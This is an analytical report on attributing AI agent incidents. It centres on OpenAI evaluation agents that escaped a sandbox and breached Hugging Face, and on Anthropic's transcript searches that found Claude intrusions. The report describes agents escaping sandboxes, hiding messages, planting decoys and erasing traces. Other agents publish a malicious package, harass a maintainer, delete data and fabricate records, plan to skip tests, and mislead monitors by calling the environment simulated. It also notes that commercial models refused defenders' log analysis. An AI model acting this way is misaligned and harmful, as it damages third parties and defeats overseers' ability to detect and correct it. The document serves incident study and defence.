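# AI developers and compute providers as sources of evidence for attributing incidents

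## The questions attribution must answer and who holds the records

Attribution means finding out who or what carried out an incident, and on whose behalf. Investigators of computer break-ins have done this for decades, but AI agents make it harder. An AI agent is an AI model that someone has given tools and a goal, and that carries out many steps without being told each one. The victim sees the damage an agent does, but the records that could show whose agent it was are usually with the developer that built the model or with a compute provider, a company (often a cloud operator) that rents out computing power.

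In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, found an AI agent in its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff could rebuild the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, but they still did not know which model the agent ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or one that anyone can download. Neither was right, because the agent ran on OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal security test, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later confirmed.

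### Five questions

An investigator in Hugging Face's position has five things to find out:

1. Was an AI system acting, or people with ordinary software?
2. Whose model was it?
3. Did anyone direct it?
4. Who was the customer, meaning the person or organisation on whose account or machines the model ran?
5. Was a state behind the customer?

The order is convenient, because an answer often tells the investigator whose records to ask for next. But no answer supplies the next one.

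Thousands of actions over a weekend suggest automation, but not necessarily an AI system, since ordinary scripts are fast too. An investigator who is sure an agent was involved still has to work out its role. The maintainer of AI Investigations, a small open site for practitioners, separates cases where the AI system caused the harm itself, where people used it as a tool, and where somebody attacked it, and warns that an investigator rarely knows at the start which of these it is. The categories also overlap. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a browsing agent that starts sending out data because of instructions a stranger planted in a web page, although the owner of the account wanted none of this.

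Identifying the model narrows an investigator's search to one company's records, which may cover a great many customers. Identifying the customer still leaves open what the customer wanted. A directed action is one that a person asked for or approved, in detail or in outline. An autonomous action is one that the AI system chose and nobody asked for or approved, though a person may have set the wider task. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for how courts should deal with harm by agents, includes a case in which a user gives an agent a broad networking task around Davos, and the agent finds contacts, negotiates and commits the user to a sponsorship payment. The agent is clearly the user's, but to decide whether the user approved the payment, the court would have to examine the instructions, the approvals and the warnings on the screen.

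The gap between identifying a customer and identifying a state existed before AI. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person who launched the intrusion, and to the party ultimately responsible, and uses an invented case to show that these can all differ. In it, a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco is attacked from a computer in Arkansas. The Arkansas computer belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about the attack. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken it over. Two weeks earlier, the head of the group had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service. They did not discuss hacking, but the friend mentioned having trouble with a Defense Department facility in San Francisco.

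Readers of Lin's case know every fact but can still disagree about who is responsible. Lin therefore asks what the decision-maker wants to do. Someone who wants to stop the traffic needs to identify the machine, a prosecutor needs to identify George, and a foreign ministry needs to know what the dinner amounted to. Lin's scheme does not obviously accommodate an AI agent that acted autonomously, because there may be no equivalent of George, only a person who set the agent a different task.

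Sometimes an investigation stalls with several of these questions unanswered. In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to the software library Matplotlib. After the maintainer rejected it, the agent researched the maintainer and published a personal attack. According to AI Investigations, nobody has reliably identified who deployed the agent, and people dispute whether it acted on its own.

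### How sure an attribution is

Since the answers rest on partial records, a careful analyst states how firm an attribution is. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for intelligence analysts from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), divides that statement into two parts. The first is likelihood, on a seven-band scale where "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. The second is the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and on the reasoning. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

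Private investigators use similar language. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, from the security company Sophos, reserves "high confidence" for judgments based on consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little room for deception, and adds that such judgments can still be wrong. "Low confidence" covers information that is fragmentary, dated or poorly corroborated. By that standard, a single company's account of what its own model did would be unlikely to merit high confidence by itself, however detailed it was.

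Doubt also accumulates across the five steps. Suppose an investigator is 95 percent sure of each step, given the steps before it. The probability that the whole account is right (an AI system, this model, on someone's instructions, from this customer, for that state) is then 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. On the ODNI scale, each step is "almost certain" but the whole account is only "likely". At 80 percent per step, the probability falls to about 33 percent, which is "unlikely" on the same scale. So an investigator should give a degree of confidence for each answer, and a reader should be wary of a single figure for all five. The think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that the states it studied gave any level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of their public attributions.

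A mistaken attribution between hostile states can do more harm than the original incident. Kastelic (2022), in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, notes that an attacker's nationality or the country an attack came from is not enough to make a state legally responsible; the accuser has to show a link, such as instruction or control. A state that suffers a wrongful act may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the wrongdoer stop. If it picks the wrong state, its countermeasures themselves breach international law. If it treats the operation as an armed attack and responds with force, Kastelic's worst case extends to nuclear weapons. OpenAI's escaped models reached a company that called in forensic specialists and the police. If they had reached a rival government's network, officials there would have found an American developer's model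 inside it and, at first, no evidence that it had escaped rather than been sent.

### The kinds of record

Which records each party could hold depends on how an agent runs. Usually, a program on the customer's machine sends the model a request containing the task and any tool results so far. The model returns text, often including a tool call, such as a command to run or a page to fetch. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the next request, and repeats the process. If a developer hosts the model, everything the model reads and writes passes through the developer's servers, but what the program does between requests does not.

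A usage record is anything a provider stores about the use of its service. The plainest kind is account and payment data, meaning names, billing addresses, card details, and the times, network addresses and devices of customer logins. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) surveyed what compute providers collect and found that they already gather all of this. It also warns that customers can fake much of it, which is why there are customer identification schemes (banks call them "know your customer", or KYC) that have providers check who the customer really is.

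Requests and outputs record what the model read and wrote. Chocron and colleagues assume a log that stores the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each call to the model. Arranged in order with the tool calls, these entries form a transcript of one run. A transcript is probably the most valuable record for attribution, because it connects an account to particular acts. It is also the most sensitive, and some customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store their requests and outputs after answering them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

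Many models also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, before or between its actions. The trace is most directly relevant to whether anyone directed the agent. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose trace openly stated a plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code had to pass. But they caution that a trace does not always reflect the process that produced the action. AI Investigations' maintainer advises treating whatever an agent writes about itself as an artifact rather than testimony. The site's case files illustrate the risk with a coding agent from the company Replit, which deleted a live database in July 2025 and then fabricated records.

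A tool call is recorded in the transcript, which contains the call as the model wrote it and the result as the program passed it back, and in the logs of the bank, code host or website that received it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that such a service has information only about the part of an agent's activity that involves it. Even a full transcript can lack relevant information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log may not show that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

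Network flows record which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. A victim has more of these records than any other kind of evidence. Some are indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an address or a stolen credential, that others can check against their own logs. Tracing them to a person is slow and often fails. In Lin's example, the investigators need Karen's internet provider to say who had a certain address at a certain hour, but the provider may have already deleted that log, or many customers may have shared the address.

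Billing records for computing time are the hardest records to fake. A compute provider knows which chips a customer rented and for how many hours, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers can hardly alter this information, if at all. But it reveals little about what the chips were doing. Providers can infer something about that from power draw and traffic between machines. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier sorted AI workloads among ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, though on cleaner data than a working cloud would yield. Such evidence might establish that a customer was running a large model, but not that the model was breaking into anything, and providers cannot normally retain or inspect the customer's code and data.

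### Who holds them

How the attacker got access to the model mostly determines which of these records anyone else holds. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them, so its developer holds no usage records. The table leaves out the victim, which has its own logs in every setting.

| Setting | Account and payment | Requests, outputs and reasoning traces | Tool calls and results | Network flows | Computing time |
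|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer, unless the contract rules out storage | Developer has the text of them; the customer's machine has what actually ran | Developer, for connections to its service | Developer, as usage billed to the account |
| Same model resold through a cloud | Cloud operator | Cloud operator, developer or both, depending on their contract | As for requests and outputs | Cloud operator, for connections to its service | Cloud operator |
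| Open-weight model on rented machines | Compute provider | Customer only | Customer only | Compute provider, in outline | Compute provider |
| Open-weight model on private machines | Nobody | Owner of the machines only | Owner only | Owner's internet provider, perhaps briefly | Owner only |
| Developer's internal tests | Developer, as staff and project records | Developer | Developer | Developer, and its compute provider if it rents | Developer, and its compute provider if it rents |

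Usage records may exist even when the model is open-weight. Chocron and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve open-weight models to paying customers and can log calls by account, as a developer does. For an investigator, this is much closer to the case of a resold model than to that of a rented machine.

Even in the best-documented settings, nobody outside the attacker's side has all the evidence. The victim can see the actions and the traffic, but neither identifies an account. The developer has the account and the transcript but no efficient way to tell which of its many sessions an outside complaint refers to. A provenance record would connect the two sets of evidence by tying an output or action to the model, version and account that produced it. Chocron and colleagues observe that the traffic that reached Hugging Face offered no standard way to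 identify OpenAI, and the attribution came only when the two companies' separate investigations converged.

Chocron and colleagues think that existing methods are sufficient for any single incident and that the problem is the number of incidents. That seems right where a company holds a transcript. It is too optimistic where the model runs on a private machine, because an investigator may have no provider to ask. Where a contract has prevented storage, attribution depends on luck. In internal tests, the developer is its own customer and holds nearly all the records, so an outsider who wants to know whether anybody directed the model has to rely on the developer.

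The proposals for keeping such records come from two lines of work, neither of which began with a case like Hugging Face's. The first concerned compute providers. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large-scale computing check their customers as banks do, and in March 2024 Heim and colleagues extended the idea to record keeping, partly to help attribute incidents. Their main concern was the training and large-scale use of the most advanced models, so they aimed the checks at the few customers who rent chips in very large numbers and would leave the vast majority of workloads alone. The second line began in January 2024, when Chan and colleagues asked how outsiders could learn where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for this purpose.

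The focus on very large customers matters for the table's third row because an intruder could rent enough machines to run an open-weight model and stay far below the scale at which Heim and colleagues wanted providers to look closely. Hugging Face's staff ran such a model on the company's own infrastructure to analyse the intrusion, after commercial models had refused the work.

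## Matching a victim's traces to the developer whose model was used

Hugging Face's staff used the open-weight model to produce a timeline of the intrusion within hours, but they still did not know whose agent it was. They found out on 20 July 2026, a week after the agent's last action, in an exchange with OpenAI about stolen credentials.

The intruders were OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the internet. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions, and broke in to get them. The dates below come from the two companies' accounts.

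| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | No intrusion yet | Agents reach the internet and take over a sandbox belonging to someone else |
| 11–13 | Agents run commands on production servers until staff cut off their access | Nobody connects the tests with an attack |
| 16–17 | Publishes its disclosure on the 16th, with the model unknown | Asks on the 17th, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
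| 19 | Investigation continues | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in the research systems |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch |

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Hugging Face had learned of it only that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

On 17 July, OpenAI asked the victim whether it had been attacked too, which shows how little OpenAI knew about an attack its own agents had carried out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact a day earlier, based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference in August.

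Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) differs from OpenAI's account on two points. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three unnamed people told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, which conflicts with the enquiry of 17 July. They may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility. The second difference, which is harder to reconcile, concerns what started OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI credits an automated alert on 19 July, but Reuters' sources described staff spotting clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Reuters could not establish what had prompted the staff to look.

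If the alert came first, OpenAI's monitoring worked, though late. If staff searched the logs because they had read Hugging Face's disclosure, the victim's decision to publish led to the match, and a victim that kept quiet might never have learned whose model was used. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story had "several inaccuracies" but did not describe them. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, could not determine which came first because their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

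### What each party held

Hugging Face had logs from its own platform, including the machines that process datasets and the interface customers use to reach them. The logs recorded what the intruder did inside the platform, but they were poor evidence of where it came from because the agents worked through other people's computers and accounts.

The most important of these was a sandbox at Modal, a compute provider. One of Modal's customers had put an application for CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, online without requiring a login. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*) that this let anyone run code there, and said Modal's own platform was not compromised. An agent took over the sandbox on 9 July while looking for test solutions. It found none, but the agents then used the sandbox as their base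 for the attack on Hugging Face.

For attribution, Modal's customer was in the same position as Karen in Lin's example. If an investigator had traced the attack to the sandbox and asked Modal who held the account, Modal would have correctly named the customer, who was not the intruder. Customer identification would not have helped, since the customer was genuine and the intruder had never opened an account.

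The agents left logs on the sandbox, and Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of them while fighting off the intrusion. They used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, grouped into roughly 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and matched them to the platform's own logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives these figures in its summary, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The figures cover only the actions that staff could recover, so the true total may be higher.

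*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, gives a daily count of the recovered actions. The agents carried out 4,914 of them, more than a quarter, on 9 and 10 July, before they had run any command on Hugging Face's servers. Without the sandbox logs, a victim with only its own logs would have missed most of this preparation. The recovered logs also contained answers submitted to an evaluation for marking, which criminals do not usually submit.

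Another outside account linked the two companies' evidence. It belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" and describes as a platform for storing software files. By 9 July the agents had a credential for the account that somebody had already exposed publicly. Until 13 July they used the account to store more credentials, attack code and data returned by the services they queried.

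OpenAI held the rest of the evidence in its network and system logs, the stored runs of its models with their reasoning traces, and the contents of Artifactory, an internal software package server that the agents had used as a message board. According to Chaos Labs, OpenAI reviewed seven billion logs. Only OpenAI's records could tie an action to a particular model. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells. It also found that a GPT-5.6 agent took a credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see that someone had read the rows, but not which of the two models had done it.

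### Why the match was convincing

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from the Organization 1 account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while cleaning up after the intrusion. OpenAI concluded from this only that the companies were possibly investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

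Taken alone, each of these traces could have come from someone else. Some of the credentials the agents used had been public, including 14 that one agent found in an open dataset. Anyone could have collected those, so they are much weaker evidence than the credentials the agents took from inside Hugging Face's production systems. The Organization 1 credential had also been public, and a second intruder might have used the same account. Unlike the other traces, the server name belongs to one company, but someone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted it.

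The three items together are much stronger evidence than any one alone. If, for illustration, each had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in both investigations by coincidence, and the three were independent, the chance of all three doing so would be 1 in 8,000. They were not quite independent, because an intruder who hunts for leaked credentials could easily obtain both Hugging Face's and Organization 1's. But that intruder would still have no reason to leave behind the name of OpenAI's server.

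It is also hard to believe that someone framed OpenAI, because the two companies reached the shared account by different routes. Hugging Face started from the attack, while OpenAI worked from inside its own network, analysing a file that its agents had used in an ExploitGym run. An outsider who left false clues at Hugging Face would also have had to make OpenAI's internal records lead to the same account. By the end of 20 July, the finding that OpenAI's agents were involved seems to have merited "almost certain" on the ODNI scale. OpenAI said the next day that two of its models were responsible, but did not describe in detail what each had done until 26 August.

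### What delayed it

OpenAI staff saw warning signs well before Hugging Face had anything to report. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

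The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked Artifactory offline. This time staff found that an intruder had gained administrator access. They took the server down, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not realise that the message board existed or understand what it meant that agents were communicating.

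All of this came before the Hugging Face intrusion and could not have identified it. But it would have given somebody at OpenAI good reason to check the company's own tests on 16 July, when Hugging Face described an autonomous agent that seemed to run on security-research software. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Reuters' sources say the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

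OpenAI had many test runs share a single Artifactory credential, which probably also made the records harder to interpret. An entry in the server's log could show that an agent had done something without identifying the agent or the run, and staff would have had to work that out from other records. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential after the July outage.

The alert that finally produced a lead was about a different attack, in which agents turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. The monitoring tool flagged unusual requests there involving identities and permissions. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when their intrusion was complete, that alert would not have gone off.

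Hugging Face's staff also had trouble reading the traffic in their logs, because the agents had split their messages into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. A plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that had passed through. Staff found the rest after reproducing the key.

The agents also had not set up any server that an investigator could trace to a buyer. According to noze, they sent commands and results through public services, including text-sharing sites, more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that records web requests, and datasets on Hugging Face itself. Investigators therefore had no domain registration or hosting bill to work from, though these are often good places to start in an ordinary investigation. Some of the recorded activity was a decoy, and Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation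 by outside researchers, found attempts to remove traces.

The commercial models whose safeguards blocked requests to analyse the attack logs were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. The safeguards blocked them because a log full of working attack code looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender submits it. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to decode the messages and build a tool for examining the agents' actions, and the stolen credentials never left the company's own machines.

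The refusals probably added little to the delay. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the company had its timeline by 16 July. Over the next four days, nobody compared that evidence with OpenAI's, even though the two companies were in contact on 17 July. If Hugging Face had found the Artifactory server's name by then, one question to OpenAI might have established whose model was used.

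### If OpenAI had not looked

Without OpenAI's investigation, somebody at Hugging Face would have had to work from the evidence the agents left. The server's name was the best lead. Even if it had been planted, an investigator would have known from it which company to ask.

The choice of target was another clue. The agents had taken five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, and the sandbox logs contained submissions to those evaluations. An investigator could reasonably have guessed that somebody's test had gone wrong. That would have shortened the list of suspects, but not to one, because the ExploitGym paper and code are public and anyone with a capable model could run the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models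 had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

An investigator could also have asked the companies between the victim and OpenAI. Modal might have had records of which addresses connected to its customer's sandbox, and Organization 1 might have known who logged in to the staging account. The agents were reaching the internet through OpenAI's Artifactory server, so some of those addresses should have belonged to OpenAI or its cloud operator. Others would not have, because the agents also relayed requests through unrelated services. The companies would have had to keep the records and share them, either willingly or because the police compelled them.

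A more direct approach would have been for Hugging Face to ask every large developer to search its own systems. A developer could seldom find the right session from a description of the attack alone, but might find it from exact strings and times. Hugging Face could have sent the name of the staging account and hashes of the stolen credentials. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. A developer can compare it with hashes of the credentials in its own logs, but cannot feasibly recover a long random credential from it. The agents had shared stolen credentials on OpenAI's message board, so such a search would have had a fair chance of finding them. This approach depends on developers being willing to search and to report what they find. Schneier thought there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. In that case, Hugging Face might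 have had a foreign company's server name in its logs but no one at the company willing to compare records.

Much of the evidence was also public. The agents had stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories, two of which were still open when the security company HiddenLayer examined them. Hugging Face had also passed the agents' files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service whose subscribers can download them. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 such items. *Swarm traces* uses public information to describe a swarm of 700 agents. This work shows how much of an attack outsiders can reconstruct, but not that they could have named the developer, because both teams knew from the start that the agents were OpenAI's.

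### Identifying a model from its behaviour

The remaining possibility is to recognise the model by its behaviour, and there is some evidence that this can work. In September 2026, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that someone had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and, as early as 13 May, used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Wiedermann-Moeller attributed the activity to OpenAI's agents. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, agreed that it matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", as did Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

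They were very likely right, but they had more evidence than behaviour alone. By then OpenAI had reported that on 13 May one of its agents used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. An investigator who finds activity on the same site and date, by the same method, is adding detail to a known event. Hegel's comparison also relied on published descriptions of what OpenAI's agents do, few of which existed before the July attack. Without them, Hugging Face could not have made the same identification on 16 July. Hegel has urged AI companies to release more data when their agents affect other people's systems, which would make later comparisons easier.

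DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, is a clearer case of outsiders finding agents, though the agents' behaviour was again only part of the evidence. Von Arx and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they were searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity in late August when they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. According to the technology site tbreak, about half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. tbreak also reported that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the activity began. The visits are stronger evidence than the names or the traffic, because anyone can pick an account name and Azure has many customers, but an impostor could not easily arrange visits by OpenAI employees.

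Model fingerprinting, the study of how to tell models apart by their output, offers more formal methods. Researchers usually either put chosen questions to an unknown model and compare its answers with those of known models, or train a classifier on text from each candidate. Neither works well for a break-in, because the investigator has mostly commands and attack code instead of ordinary prose, and cannot question the intruder directly. The investigator might be able to plant questions in files that an agent is likely to read, but the agent may ignore them. Swarm traces found that the agents in July ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

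Both methods also need samples from the right model. The model behind most of the July intrusion was for internal research only, and few people even at OpenAI used it, so outsiders had no samples to train a classifier on. They could have used GPT-5.6 Sol as a stand-in, but OpenAI had run both models without the instructions and safeguards that its customers get. When OpenAI later ran a model in ExploitGym with the ChatGPT software and instructions, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An investigator relying on a fingerprint of the commercial product might well have wrongly ruled out OpenAI.

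Methods of attack are even less reliable as a signature, because agents copy them. A GPT-5.6 agent reproduced the exploit that the research model had used against Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model found forging code and key material that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. All three models were OpenAI's, so confusing them would not have led anyone to the wrong developer. But HiddenLayer and others have since described the July tools in detail, so anybody's agent could now use the same techniques, and someone who wanted to blame OpenAI could instruct an agent to use them.

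Signs of automation are easier to find than signs of a particular model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, listed several indicators of AI use in another intrusion, where the attacker had directed an agent to leave the victim an 80-page report on the victim's security. That kind of evidence can establish that an AI system was acting. To find out whose model it was, an investigator would do better to treat any resemblance to a known model as a reason to contact its developer, and then send that developer the credentials, account names and times to search for.

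## Searching a developer's records for incidents nobody reported

Hugging Face could give OpenAI information to compare with its own records because Hugging Face staff had noticed a break-in. Often nobody notices an incident, so the developer has to search its transcripts without a complaint to start from and without knowing whether there is anything to find.

Anthropic began searching its records for unreported incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they had found three intrusions into real organisations across six runs. They notified the organisations on 27 July but could reach only two at first, and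 neither had detected anything.

All three intrusions came from tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, including a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

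Even a victim that had noticed the incident would have struggled to trace it to Anthropic. Claude had registered its PyPI account with a disposable email address, as a criminal might, and nothing about such an account suggests that it was part of a developer's test.

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Sampling is a reasonable way to find common problems but a poor way to find rare ones. If staff had picked 1 percent of the 141,006 runs at random, they would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six runs involved in the incidents. At 10 percent, they would still have been slightly more likely than not to miss all six. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested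 the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The complaint seems fair, since a competitor's disclosure prompted the search.

### The batch that the July search missed

To disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic reported in September that staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. The transcripts recorded a fourth intrusion, from January.

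SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its assigned target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so. It then broke into an outside organisation's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its computing budget ran out. The transcript had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. Anthropic would not have found it by reading the 141,006 runs more carefully, because the transcript was not among them.

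So Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations outside cybersecurity, logs of agents started by other agents, and reinforcement learning runs, in which a model trains on tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's list does not mention customers' conversations, so the result is little evidence of what customers' agents may have done unnoticed.

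The company first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that had them, or 1.9 percent of the total. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

### Why rare incidents are hard to find

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. When events are this rare, most of the transcripts that even an accurate reviewer flags are false alarms.

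Suppose Claude wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts. That would produce 9,200 false alarms among 9.2 million transcripts. Even if Claude caught all seven real cases, only about one flag in 1,300 would be correct. A person spending ten minutes on each flag would need more than 1,500 hours to review them all. Without the first stage, there would be 481,000 false alarms, which would take about 80,000 hours to review.

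Staff could make the reviewer stricter about what it flags. At one false alarm in 100,000, they would have only 92 false alarms to read. But a stricter reviewer also misses real cases that look ambiguous. If it caught only half of the seven real cases, it would miss three or four, and probably nobody would notice because no victim had complained.

The first stage could also lose real cases, since it discarded 98 percent of the transcripts on a fairly crude test. One important advantage of the test was that a public network address appears in the transcript whatever the model believes about its surroundings. Reasoning traces are less dependable. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read them and found that the monitors would have missed the PyPI intrusion, because Claude kept writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic itself gave that explanation too much weight in July and later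 revised it.

Finding the four known incidents again is modest evidence that the search worked. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time, and one that catches 80 percent would do so 41 percent of the time, so the search could easily be missing one incident in five. The four also all came from the same partner's evaluations, and Anthropic already knew about them, so a different kind of intrusion might be harder to recognise.

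Few developers could run a search of this size, and they have a reason not to try, since a developer that never looks for incidents may have nothing to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows of the incident.

Detecting an incident as it happens avoids some of these difficulties. Since July, Anthropic has added a classifier to its internal cyber evaluations that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm only ends a test run, and the company does not have to find the incident in an archive months later.

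### The UK institute's 43 runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had far fewer records to search. On 28 July, it discovered that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had been acting against real people and organisations, and published an incident report on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

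Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Someone who read five of the runs at random would have had a 71 percent chance of finding at least one of the nine, and an institute with 43 transcripts can also read them all.

The institute traced 17 of 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. The institute was running the tests, so it presumably knew which model was in each, but an outsider would have found it hard to tell which model had taken each action.

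One of the 17 actions shows why a single transcript may not be enough. After a human reviewer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rejected an agent's submission, the agent publicly posted a summary of its progress and invited other automated systems to continue. A separate agent later found the message and continued the work. An investigator with only the later agent's transcript would see it acting on a message from an unknown source. They would need the transcript of the earlier run to learn that both agents came from the same evaluation.

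eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting real-world harm and said no model had escaped its sandbox. That may be why the incident could easily have gone unreported, since a reviewer who rejects a bad submission has little reason to investigate who sent it.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In its wider searches, Anthropic had looked for intrusions as serious as those it already knew about. Once it had found no more, it started looking for less serious incidents. On 9 October, Anthropic described four kinds in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening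 services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool.

Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of incidents or the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so an outsider cannot tell how common such actions were. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) relays press reports that Anthropic's agents had also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August, when the transcript review was already under way.

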